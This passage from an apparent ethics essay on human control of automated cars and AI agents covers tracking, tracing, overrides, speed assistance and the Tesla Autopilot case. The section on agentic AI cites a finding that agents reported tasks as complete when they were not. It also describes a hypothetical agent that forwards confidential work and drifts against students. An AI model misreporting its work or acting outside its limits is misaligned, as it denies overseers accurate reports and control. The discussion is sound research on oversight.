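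*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent evidence. It covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

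A fall of 6 percentage points is large for experienced doctors over so short a period. However, the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' working conditions may also have changed. The lower rate also doesn't show whether the doctors had become less skilled or were searching less carefully because they had got used to a machine that pointed things out.

There is less evidence for drivers. The interviews contain a single remark, from a Tesla owner who said that switching the system off felt like starting to drive all over again. The 2014 meta-analysis found poorer performance after failures, which could partly reflect lost skill, but lost awareness is probably the better explanation because laboratory sessions are short.

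Even so, the possibility exposes a weakness in the city car's requirements. They include one test of the driver, before the automated mode unlocks, but no later check that the driver can still handle roadworks after two years in which the car has done nearly all the driving. Design B's driver is the most exposed to this problem, because A's driver practises on every trip and C's passenger never has to take over.

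### More behaviour to understand

A driver can learn how a car behaves if it only keeps its lane and its distance. Design C also has to decide whether a person at the kerb wants to cross, when to edge past a delivery van, and what to do if a police officer waves it through a red light. To meet (a), somebody has to understand more behaviour, and more of it depends on the circumstances.

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has described how this affects military commanders. In Saxon's list, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reproduce, a general who is considering an autonomous weapon must assess:

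- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular battle;
- whether the mission may require closer human supervision;
- whether the general or their staff could deactivate it immediately;
- how robust its software is, and whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
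- how well its operators or monitors, if it has any, have been trained in the technology and the law.

Commanders already need to know some of this about ordinary weapons, such as their range and explosive power. The larger change concerns the laws of war. Soldiers who attack in person can judge during the attack whether the people they face are civilians. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand how well its software will identify civilians in a situation nobody has seen yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that commanders will not necessarily manage all this just because official procedures require it.

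The city car's driver has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Before a trip in design B, the driver would ideally know how the car handles hidden crossings, wet leaves over road markings and children on scooters, and which of these it will meet on the way. The display of the next known limit can warn only of limits that the engineers have identified.

Drivers can also learn from a car's mistakes, but better tracking makes those mistakes rarer. Suppose a driver meets 100 of the difficult test situations in a year. On the invented scores, design A would mishandle about 20 of them, B 10 and C 4. Four mistakes are much better for pedestrians than 20, but they give the driver little to learn from, especially if each has a different cause.

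Drivers may not notice how little they understand. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, counted 54 instances in the Tesla interviews in which drivers felt safe. In 13 of these, the car had not done what the driver wanted or expected. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could quickly override the car, which is compatible with good supervision. Another was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that did not look faster but proved faster some seconds later. That driver came to trust a decision without being able to explain or predict it.

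For these reasons, a wider range of behaviour mainly weakens (a), though perhaps not permanently. If the car behaves consistently and its maker explains it well, drivers may learn to predict even complicated behaviour, much as people learn to predict a colleague. How far they can do so is an open question, which the Tesla interviews do not resolve.

### Fewer choices, less ownership

Sub-condition (b) depends on how people see their own role. A driver who brakes too late has done something wrong and usually knows it. If the car brakes too late while the driver watches, the driver has only failed to prevent it. As the car makes more of the decisions, the driver may see its actions as events that happen to them.

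Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite earlier work arguing that people who increasingly depend on computers for their decisions can feel less responsible for the consequences. They see this as one reason commanders may not regard a weapon's actions as their own, and suggest lack of training and experience as another.

The Tesla interviews provide some evidence against this. Nineteen drivers said they had to maintain control and were responsible for the car, and the researchers reported no group who denied it. One said that a driver who blamed Autopilot would lose in court. This suggests that drivers can delegate the steering and still expect others to blame them for a crash, which is what (b) requires.

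But the interviews are a weak test. The researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so up to four drivers could have rejected responsibility without the results showing it. Tesla also requires drivers to agree that they are responsible before they can turn on Autopilot, so some of the 19 may have been repeating that agreement, as the city car's drivers might after tapping the on-screen confirmation.

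Accepting responsibility also did not make all drivers behave responsibly. Some admitted that they put weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register their hands. A driver who does this may fully expect to take the blame for a crash and still not be watching, in which case (b) holds but (a) fails. There is therefore little direct evidence that automation weakens (b) in drivers, and asking them to accept responsibility more explicitly would do little about the failure that the interviews found.

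### More people behind each outcome

When a car handles a crossing by itself, the outcome depends on the people who chose its sensors, wrote and tested its software, decided where it may drive and described it to customers. Each of them may reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with the danger, like the programmers who left a weapon's use to its commanders. This division of work can damage sub-condition (a), because the driver knows less about the car, and sub-condition (b), because everyone can hold somebody else responsible.

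The US federal court case *Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of such a dispute. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

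Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes what the driver, McGee, and Tesla had each done before the crash. McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road, although the instructions restricted it to divided motorways without crossing traffic. He had also pressed the accelerator and was well above the speed limit of 45. Tesla had designed the car so that Autopilot would switch on there. If a driver ignored the warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot, but only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee's car had disabled Autopilot for this reason 23 times in three months, including once on the drive that ended in the crash.

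The two sides disagreed about what McGee understood. According to Fortune (2025), the lawsuit alleged that he relied on Autopilot to slow down or stop when it detected something in the way. If so, he overestimated the car and lacked the understanding that (a) requires. The plaintiffs could also cite a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". A driver who believed that would have little reason to supervise the car and might not see its actions as their own.

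Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, but in August 2025 the jury assigned him 67 per cent of the responsibility and the company 33 per cent. Tesla was to pay about 43 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the victim was a bystander, which is unusual in fatal Autopilot crashes. With the same division of fault, a driver who sued over their own injuries would have received nothing in most US states.

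In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is from July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, so the division of responsibility may still change.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other associations, supports Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should also have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. The associations reply that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that the braking feature could have made the car stop for imaginary dangers. They add that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, because the driver was holding down the accelerator and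 had overridden the safety features.

The case is limited evidence of how autonomy affects attention, because people also search for dropped phones in ordinary cars, and McGee might have crashed in one. But the 23 penalties show that the car had repeatedly detected that he was not supervising it, and its design let him carry on each time. If Tesla expected him to supervise the car and make up for its limits, it had a poor basis for that expectation.

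The verdict also shows that responsibility can be divided without being lost, since the jury's two shares add up to 100 per cent. But a legal finding of fault does not settle whether tracing was satisfied, because the jury did not have to identify one person who met both sub-conditions. One share went to Tesla, and a company can pay damages even if nobody inside it both understood the danger and expected to answer for it.

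### From an unaware operator to a responsibility gap

Nearly all the evidence concerns people who still had a job to do, such as pilots, doctors and drivers who had to supervise their cars. It shows that people in such roles tend to know less about what is happening as the machine does more. This does not establish that greater autonomy creates responsibility gaps, because a gap exists only if nobody else meets both sub-conditions.

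The passenger in Design C has no supervising role, so a tracing score of 0.40 does not mean that the passenger is neglecting a duty. A taxi passenger would also do badly if asked what the driver was about to do, but this would not be a responsibility gap, because the driver can answer. The low score shows that the passenger in Design C is a poor candidate for tracing, but it does not show whether there is a better one.

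An operator who is unaware at the time of a crash may still be responsible for it. Like the drunk driver, a driver who picks up a phone makes that choice while still able to see the risk, and others can trace the crash to it. McGee's jury may have reasoned this way when it gave him the larger share of the responsibility.

This reply works less well for lapses that nobody chooses. A driver who has watched a faultless car for an hour may drift off. Suryana and colleagues cite Banks and others, who consider it ethically questionable to blame drivers for failures that arise from the design of such systems. The disagreement is about how much drivers can control their inattention. The pooled driving studies found a general tendency to look away, which suggests that the design is partly responsible. But many of the Tesla drivers reported that they kept both hands on the wheel, so the design does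 not make inattention inevitable. A fair judgement would have to distinguish a driver who texts from one who drifts off, and a record of the last 30 seconds before a crash may not be enough to do that.

Autonomy is also distinct from tracking. The experiments varied how much the machine did, but none measured how well it responded to societal reasons. A car that ignored pedestrians could make its driver just as inattentive if it seemed reliable on the driver's usual streets. A better night camera might improve tracking without taking over any of the driver's tasks, although the driver's attention could still fall if they came to trust the car more. Better tracking is likely to weaken tracing when it takes work away from an operator who is supposed to supervise, or gives that operator more confidence in the machine. Moving from design A to design B does both, unless the team keeps the driver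 involved, for example through shared steering.

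## How protecting awareness and accountability can weaken tracking

A team that wants to keep design B's driver involved can let the driver overrule the car, require the car to request confirmation before it acts, limit the car to behaviour that people can explain, or record everything for later investigation. Each requirement helps someone understand the system or answer for it, but can also make the system respond less well to traffic law, pedestrian safety or other societal reasons.

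### A right to override

It seems unfair to hold drivers responsible for something they cannot change. An override lets them change it, and others can later ask about a driver's choice to use it. But the override also lets one person set aside reasons that everyone shares.

Suppose the city car's driver is late and uses an override to travel at 45 km/h where the limit is 30. By the earlier formula, the car then needs about 19 metres to stop instead of 10. Its sensors detect a pedestrian at 20 metres, so the driver has used up nearly all of the safety margin without the pedestrian's agreement.

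An override can also improve tracking. If the car reads a 30 sign on a side street and slows down on a fast main road, the driver can correct the mistake by pressing the accelerator. Whether an override helps or harms tracking depends on how often the car is wrong and what drivers use the override for, and Europe now has some experience of both.

### Speed assistance in new European cars

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required intelligent speed assistance in every newly registered car since July 2024. The system works out the speed limit from road signs, map data or both and helps the driver keep to it.

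The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the car to show the limit when the driver exceeds it, and either to warn the driver or to try to hold the speed down. If the manufacturer chooses a warning sound, it starts after 6 seconds when the driver is slightly over the limit and after 3 seconds when at least 30 per cent over. The sound can last at most 5 seconds, to avoid annoying people. A driver who stays at 45 in a 30 zone therefore hears one short warning and can then continue without another.

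The law lets drivers override the system in two ways. They can exceed the limit while it is on, or they can switch it off until they next start the car.

The Commission says the driver always remains responsible for obeying traffic rules because the system has limits. It assists as well as it can, but signs may be missing, damaged, misplaced or hard to see in bad weather. The off switch also had a political purpose. Evo's *Speed limiters are now mandatory in the UK* quotes the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, as accepting it "to aid public acceptance at introduction".

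The concern about errors is reasonable. To gain approval, a system must identify the correct speed limit over at least 90 per cent of the test distance. The British testing organisation Thatcham Research ran a harder test, checking three cars at the points where the limit changes. According to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research calls for Intelligent Speed Assist rethink*, the worst car was right over 91 per cent of the distance but at only 74 per cent of the changes. The best car scored 98 and 90 per cent. A car that reads one sign correctly and then drives 10 kilometres is counted as correct for all 10, whereas a missed sign at the edge of a village may count for only a few hundred metres, where pedestrians are more likely to be.

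A simple calculation shows when an override helps. Let *e* be the share of the distance over which the system has the wrong limit, *c* the share of that distance over which the driver corrects the error, and *s* the share of the remaining distance over which the driver overrides a correct limit in order to speed. Compared with a car that rigidly obeys whatever limit it has read, a car with an override follows the correct limit more often only if

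*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

If the system is wrong over 10 per cent of the distance and drivers correct 80 per cent of that, the override improves tracking overall as long as drivers use it to speed over less than about 9 per cent of the remaining distance. If the system is wrong over only 2 per cent, that threshold falls to 1.6 per cent. The calculation is crude because it counts every kilometre at the wrong speed as equally bad, but it shows that as the system gets better at reading limits, less speeding is enough for the override to weaken tracking.

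### What drivers do with it

Speed assistance works while it is active. *Overall Field Trial Results* (2008) reports that speeding in British field trials fell when the researchers switched the system on and at least partly returned when they switched it off. The system reduced the highest speeds much more than the average speed. The exception was roads with a 60 mph limit, where bends and other road features already kept most drivers below the limit. The system seems to have changed how fast people drove without changing their habits much.

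Many drivers do not leave speed assistance on. The British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025. Its *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that 46 per cent of those with speed assistance said they switched it off at least some of the time, mostly because they felt they did not need it. One driver's car had given the limit in a 30 mph zone as 80. The FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026), a survey of over 13,500 members of motoring clubs in seven countries, found that many drivers considered speed assistance unreliable and used it less than adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

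Professional drivers may be more willing to keep speed assistance on. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of drivers in a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously. But Trans.info puts the figure at only 16 per cent for speed assistance, compared with 56 per cent for lane keeping.

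These surveys show how many people switch the system off, but not how fast they then drive. In *Intelligent speed assistance*, the psychologist Richard Rowe (2025) calls drivers' willingness to use the system a key limit on how many crashes it can prevent. The Commission's rules require manufacturers to report the share of driving done with the system off and the share done with the limit overridden. These data would give a better estimate of *s* than any survey, although they would not distinguish speeding from drivers correcting the system's errors.

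The override and the off switch affect responsibility differently. Drivers who press harder on the accelerator are deciding about the road in front of them and can reasonably answer for that decision, whereas those who switch the system off at the start of a trip are deciding about streets they have not reached yet and may also lose the warning that they are speeding. The off switch can therefore weaken both tracking and operator awareness. A better compromise may be a system that cuts engine power at the limit but lets the driver override it by pressing the pedal further. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* describes this type as the most effective.

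Drivers can also remain responsible without an override. *What It's Really Like to Drive a Car With Intelligent Speed Assist* (Streetsblog USA, 2025) describes a reporter's trial in the United States of a device with a red button for temporarily exceeding the speed limit. Where the law mandates the device, that button does not work. The driver still steers, brakes and chooses any speed up to the limit, and can be held accountable for these actions.

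### When the car itself does the speeding

With speed assistance, the driver breaks the limit by pressing the accelerator. Tesla's supervised self-driving system has a European setting, Speed Offset, that allows the car itself to drive above the limit. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports Tesla's defence that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

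European governments disagreed about this argument. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), an Estonian official said in June 2026 that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved Tesla's system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. A spokesperson for Sweden's transport administration understood that Sweden would vote for the system only if Tesla removed the speeding function. The agency that represents Sweden in the vote said it was still working out its position.

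Estonia reasons that a car that breaks traffic law is acceptable because a person can answer for it. If tracking and tracing are both necessary, a responsible driver cannot make up for a car designed to ignore the speed limit. The argument would be stronger if the setting served another societal reason, such as keeping pace with surrounding traffic, and regulators had decided that this reason should sometimes take priority over the speed limit. The argument also relies on the driver to supervise, and drivers tend to look away more when the automation is on.

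### Feeling responsible and feeling at risk

A car that makes mistakes can keep its driver alert, as the Tesla interviews suggested. Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, drove 11 cars in three months and has had cars brake for crossroads that did not exist. He concluded that even when such systems are wrong, they force people to drive consciously.

In one of the propositions accompanying the 2026 dissertation, Suryana makes the much stronger claim that operators of automated cars keep feeling responsible only if they constantly see the situation as a possible danger. The proposition refers to the chapters based on the Tesla interviews. It is deliberately bold because doctoral candidates in Delft submit such propositions for others to challenge.

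If the proposition is true, a system meant to reduce hazard has a serious problem, because every improvement that drivers notice makes them feel less responsible. Its designers could keep drivers worried by leaving real dangers in place, but that would endanger pedestrians.

The team could also add false alarms. In the earlier example, design A mishandles about 20 difficult situations a year and design B about 10, so the team would have to add 10 false alarms a year to give B's driver as many alarming moments as A's. Half of all alarms would then be false, and the driver would probably learn to discount them. The false alarms would also damage tracing, which they were meant to protect, because sub-condition (a) requires the driver to understand what the car can do, and a driver who believes the car is more dangerous than it is lacks that understanding.

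The proposition as worded is open to doubt. An accountant who signs a company's accounts may feel entirely responsible because of the role and the signature, without sensing danger from minute to minute. Also, sub-condition (b) requires understanding rather than a constant feeling, and a relaxed driver can understand their responsibility.

It is plausible that people pay attention to a machine when they think it needs their attention. A design team that accepts this can tell drivers honestly where the remaining dangers are and ask for full attention there, but it cannot expect the same attention for an hour on a quiet road. If the car is so reliable that it almost never needs the driver's attention, the driver is probably the wrong person to rely on for tracing.

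### A human decision at every step

A team could make the car wait for the driver's approval instead of relying on the driver to pay attention. This guarantees that a person takes part in every decision, but it adds a delay. No sensible team would require approval for emergency braking, because the car would take too long to stop. Suppose the city car asks the driver to confirm that there is a pedestrian ahead, and the driver takes 2 seconds to reply. Added to the car's own half-second delay, this raises the stopping distance at 30 km/h from 10 metres to almost 27, but the car detects the pedestrian at only 20 metres. To stop within that distance, it would have to slow down to about 24 km/h, and it would have no safety margin.

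Requiring the driver to approve braking also adds the driver's mistakes to the car's. The car has to detect a pedestrian in 999 of 1,000 approaches. If it does, and drivers confirm correctly 97 times in 100, with mistakes independent of the car's, the car brakes in only 969 of 1,000 approaches and fails in 31 instead of one. If either the car or the driver could brake without the other, both would fail in 3 of 100,000 approaches, but the car would stop unnecessarily more often.

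Requiring human approval is useful for actions that should happen only rarely. If a program may delete a client's files only after a person agrees, both must make a mistake before files are wrongly deleted. Approval therefore improves tracking when the main danger is a wrong action, but weakens it when the main danger is a failure to act in time.

### Approval requests in AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or answering correspondence. Many can ask for permission before they act. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* why making agents ask every time works badly. Their example is a secretary agent that sorts messages, drafts replies and arranges or declines meetings for the head of a research group. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour.

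If an agent drafts replies to 40 messages an hour and the user spends 30 seconds checking each one, checking takes 20 minutes of every hour, and the user might almost as well answer the messages without the agent. At 5 seconds each, checking takes just over 3 minutes, but the user can hardly have read the drafts. Baum and colleagues conclude that users can genuinely review every action only if the agent's work becomes a series of human decisions again, which removes the reason for having an agent.

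They report no figures on how often users approve requests without reading them, and a simple count of approvals would be hard to interpret. If 98 of 100 requests are sound, a careful user approves 98 and a careless one approves 100, so their counts are almost the same. A better measure would be the share of bad requests that users refuse. A company could estimate this share by mixing a few harmless test requests with the real ones.

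Even a careful user can miss a pattern that emerges only across many decisions. In the secretary example, the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a time conflict or short notice. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask late. The head of the group is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but could not see it from any single refusal. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six people, each time for a reasonable reason, and so circulate confidential work widely.

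These are failures to track distal reasons, and having the user approve each step does little to prevent them. With each request, the user decides whether one meeting should go ahead, when they need to ask what has happened to the students. Approving each step also takes up time the user could have spent looking at the whole week, though it does not cause the drift.

### Oversight before the agent acts

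Baum and colleagues propose that people should do more of their oversight before and after the agent's work. They call this anticipatory oversight. The user first writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as answering routine messages within a day;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts;
- considerations to weigh in unclear cases, such as the importance of supervising students;
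- triggers for handing a decision back, such as an unfamiliar request or a run of refusals to the same group.

The agent then asks the user only when a trigger applies. Afterwards, the user examines patterns in what it did and revises the agenda. The user would see from the refusals to students, for example, that the agenda had never mentioned mentoring. The proposal supplements intervention during the work, since the triggers determine when a person steps in.

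For this to count as real oversight, the technology has to meet three requirements. The agenda must express reasons, including exceptions and open questions, not just a closed list of rules. The user must be able to check what the agent did against the agenda. Changes to the agenda must take effect soon enough to matter. If a high-risk agent cannot meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it until it can. They find the current record sobering. A test by Shapira and others found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not.

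More surprisingly, Baum and colleagues conclude that the user must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it. In their view, it is enough that the user had an earlier opportunity to take precautions by writing and revising the agenda. Answering means explaining and justifying, so a user with a good explanation does not deserve blame. If the user wrote a reasonable agenda and the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer as well. Each is then fully answerable and cannot reduce their share by pointing to the other.

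This may weaken tracking less than constant approval does, because the agent does not have to wait and the user reviews the patterns in which distal reasons show up. Its weak point is tracing. Making the user answerable for everything ensures that there is someone to ask, but sub-condition (a) also requires that person to understand the agent, or be in a position to. A user could write a thoughtful agenda and still be able to say little about an unforeseeable failure except that they did not understand it. Inspection is supposed to build the missing understanding, but it takes time, and people who approve requests without reading them may not read weekly summaries either. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing.

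### Behaviour that people can explain

A person can more easily answer for a system's decisions if someone can explain why the system made them. A team could therefore accept only software whose behaviour people can explain, but there is disagreement about whether this makes the software worse.

According to one argument, requiring explainability can weaken tracking because explainable systems are a subset of all possible systems. The best explainable system can therefore at most equal the best system overall. Suppose design B, whose decisions the engineers can explain, handles 900 of 1,000 difficult street situations correctly, while a program trained on millions of recorded trips would handle 930, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Strictly requiring explainability would then mean 30 fewer correct responses per 1,000 situations, and some of those 30 might involve children between parked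 cars.

The opposing argument is that a team only ever has the best system it could find with a limited number of tests, and explanations help it find that system's faults. Without an explanation, the engineers of the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow would have had no reason to doubt its perfect score. If they had known what it relied on, they could have fixed it. Some of the 930 correct responses might depend on similar coincidences that would not hold in another city.

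Both arguments can be right, because "performance" means something different in each. In the first it means the score on a fixed set of situations, while in the second it means how the system performs when circumstances change, which is closer to the definition of tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want a system to be demonstrably responsive to reasons, so a high score that nobody can account for is incomplete evidence. Baum and colleagues are stricter. A mechanism that hides its considerations behind an opaque target fails their requirement even if it behaves correctly in every case. They also rely on the claim that if a system responds to reasons robustly enough, those same reasons can faithfully explain its behavior. If so, explanation and tracking support each other much more than the dispute suggests.

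How much accuracy a system loses by being explainable probably depends on the task. Short, readable rules can sometimes come close to complicated models when the data are a few well-chosen facts, such as income and past debts. Nobody has written such rules for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. A strict explainability requirement would therefore weaken the city car's perception much more than its decisions about what to do once it has recognised someone.

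How much an explanation requirement restricts the design also depends on who needs the explanation. A driver with 2 seconds to spare can use only a very simple one, while an investigator may have months and can rerun the software with small changes to see which ones alter the result. Requiring the driver to understand every decision therefore excludes far more systems than requiring that an investigator be able to reconstruct it. A plausible but false explanation helps neither of them, and a car that gives one after every manoeuvre may make its driver more confident while leaving them less informed.

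### Records and bystanders

Reconstructing a crash requires records, such as the city car's 30-second recordings. If these include video, they also show people who happened to be on the street. With 10 recordings a day and 20 people in each, one car would film 200 people a day, almost none of them involved in a crash.

Privacy is also a societal reason, so a car that ignores it tracks such reasons less well. The team could easily overlook this loss, because the tracking score covers only traffic law and pedestrian safety. The team could reduce the problem by storing each road user's position and speed instead of video. But investigators could then not check whether the software had misclassified a person as a shadow, since they would have only its output.

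A related conflict is between tracking and the privacy of the people in the car, and the European Union has largely settled it in favour of privacy. New cars must have an event data recorder, which drivers cannot switch off, to store the speed, the braking and the state of the safety systems around the time of a collision. The recorder may not store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis. Systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers must delete their data immediately and may not share it with anyone. The European Commission also bars speed assistance systems from keeping records of speeding, except those they need to function or to comply with other vehicle rules.

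These rules help researchers learn why cars crash, but they are much less helpful for deciding who should answer for a particular crash. The record of ignored warnings was important in George McGee's case, and the European warning systems would have deleted it. The city car's team therefore faces a conflict, because more detailed records make it easier to hold someone responsible but harder to protect the privacy of the car's passengers and the people it passes.

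### Duties that nobody can fulfil

Some requirements that seem necessary for tracing improve neither tracing nor tracking. Suppose the instructions for design B tell the driver to prevent any collision with a pedestrian that the car fails to avoid. The driver has 5 seconds to take over, which is too long when the car first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres, so even a driver who meets every requirement may be too late. The duty identifies somebody to blame without making the car respond better to pedestrians or providing a person who is capable of preventing the harm, as tracing requires.

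The team can find such requirements by asking what would get worse if it dropped them. If neither tracking nor tracing would suffer, there is no trade-off, and the team should remove the requirement. Dropping an override would usually do harm, because drivers would lose a way to correct the car. Dropping the driver's duty to catch last-second errors would harm neither tracking nor tracing, and might even improve safety if the company stopped counting on the driver and built better sensors.

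An instruction to read an agent's complete log belongs in the same group if the log is too long for anyone to read. Baum and colleagues give the extreme case of a million correct justifications that only machines can read. Requiring someone to read such a log serves no purpose, though the log might still be worth keeping for an investigator who knows what to search for.

A duty that people neglect is different from one that they cannot fulfil. In the Which? survey, 32 per cent of drivers had switched off the system that monitors attention or drowsiness, although they could have left it on. Trans.info reports that about 32 per cent of the German truck drivers had received no instruction. An employer that expects untrained drivers to understand their assistance systems asks too much of them, but could correct this with a training course. Training cannot, however, enable a driver to react in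 time to a pedestrian who is already too close.

If nobody can oversee a system, following Baum and colleagues' advice to wait is better than appointing a supervisor who is bound to fail. But the advice can be too restrictive if a team considers only one form of oversight. Nobody can supervise the city car's emergency braking while it happens, but engineers can test it under varied conditions beforehand and study the records afterwards. If those tests are good enough and someone who understands the results is prepared to answer for them, the driver's inability to intervene is not by itself a reason to keep the car off the street.

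## Setting minimum thresholds for both conditions

A team can call its test results good enough only if it has decided which results would be too poor. Satisficing, a way of choosing that the economist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s, starts from such a decision. The chooser sets a level that is good enough and accepts any option that reaches it, without searching for the best one. When several values matter, a designer sets a threshold for each, which is the minimum score an option must reach on that value to be acceptable.

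The city car's team can set one minimum for tracking and another for tracing without deciding what a hundredth on one scale is worth on the other. Similarly, someone looking for a flat might insist on two bedrooms and a rent of at most 1,200 euros without needing to know how many euros a third bedroom would be worth. Setting separate minimums also suits two conditions that are both necessary.

### Minimums based on moral obligations

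Van de Poel illustrates satisficing with the search for a refrigerant to replace CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The engineers McLinden and Didion identified the chemicals they considered acceptable in toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. Among the candidates that van de Poel compares for household refrigerators, only HFC-134a met all three thresholds. The limits on toxicity and flammability came from existing safety codes.

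Thresholds can also come from the law or company policy, but for conflicts between moral values van de Poel recommends basing them on moral obligations. He starts from trade-offs that people refuse to make. For example, someone who would betray a friend for a large enough sum of money has arguably not understood friendship. One explanation is that we are obliged to respect some values to a minimum extent. No gain elsewhere makes up for falling below that minimum, but once designers have met it, they may trade one value against another.

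He advises designers to use only clear and uncontroversial obligations, because this step should exclude only what is plainly unacceptable. People can agree more easily that an obligation exists than on how strict it should be. Hardly anyone disputes that a car must not endanger pedestrians, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it may mishandle 5 or 15 per cent of difficult street situations.

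The feasible set contains every option that designers could build with present technology. The moral opportunity set contains the feasible options that meet every morally required threshold. On a graph with tracking on one axis and tracing on the other, the feasible designs lie under a frontier that slopes downwards, because beyond a certain point designers can increase one only by reducing the other. Designs that meet both minimum thresholds lie in the upper right-hand corner of the graph. If the frontier does not reach that corner, the moral opportunity set is empty.

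Van de Poel describes an empty set as a moral dilemma, though a company with no duty to build the car can still build nothing. His own procedure leaves that possibility open:

1. Exclude every option that falls below a morally required threshold.
2. Look for new options, even if some acceptable ones remain, because a new one may be better.
3. Choose. If one acceptable option remains, take it. If several remain, compare them. If none does, decide whether to build the product at all, or whether another specification of the values would make a design acceptable without playing down an obligation.

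He offers this as one reasonable way of combining methods, and other combinations are possible.

### Measuring tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must track the relevant reasons on a "sufficient number of occasions", but they give no figure. Researchers in a Delft University of Technology project on automated driving (2017–2021) tried to express tracking mathematically. They worked out enough of it to simulate a car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist. But they could not yet describe how society's values affect the level of risk that people accept, which a team would need to know to set a minimum.

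The difficult situations used to calculate the city car's tracking score are only a sample of what happens on real streets, so the number tested matters. If design A handles 80 of 100 situations, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and its true score could be above 0.85. If it handles 800 of 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, and the team can be fairly sure that the design falls short of 0.85.

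An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 situations involve children stepping out from between parked cars. A car that doesn't respond to the children in any of those 40, and fails in 60 other situations, still scores 0.90 and would pass a minimum of 0.85. The team therefore needs a separate minimum for each important kind of situation as well as one for the whole set.

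### Measuring tracing

For tracing, the Delft project used the cascade model that Calvert describes. It builds on the work of Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, who set out the chain of control between a vehicle's components and its driver. An assessor using the cascade rates each person on a six-point scale for four aspects:

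- how far anyone or anything exerts operational control over the car;
- how far a person is involved in that control;
- how well that person can understand and use the system;
- how well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it.

The researchers applied the model to a car that either a person or the automation can drive. It scored 5 out of 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score was 2. The cascade carries a low score forward to the next aspect, so a driver who fully understood their moral responsibility could still score 2 on that aspect because they understood the system poorly.

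A team can set a threshold on such a scale, because satisficing only requires the team to tell better from worse. But a 2 out of 5 does not mean the driver has 40 per cent of the necessary understanding. The city car's minimum of 0.75, introduced below, therefore has no exact equivalent in the cascade. A team that used the cascade would have to describe what counts as a passing 3 or 4.

The city car's tracing score has the same sample-size problem as its tracking score. If design B's driver gives satisfactory answers at 70 of 100 randomly chosen moments, the true share could be as high as 79 per cent. With 1,000 moments, the margin of error is just under 3 points. These figures assume that the moments are independent, which they would not be if the examiners questioned the same 20 drivers 50 times each.

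### Are the sub-conditions all-or-nothing?

Sub-condition (a) of tracing comes in degrees because people can understand a system more or less well, even though tracing as a whole seems to be either satisfied or not. Sub-condition (b) is closer to all-or-nothing, because a driver either realises that others may rightly blame them or does not. But a driver may accept responsibility for watching the road without realising that they are also responsible for installing a safety update.

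A team therefore has to set two thresholds for tracing: how much a driver must understand at a given moment to pass, and at what share of moments the driver must pass. A low minimum share ensures little understanding if the examiners' questions are also very easy.

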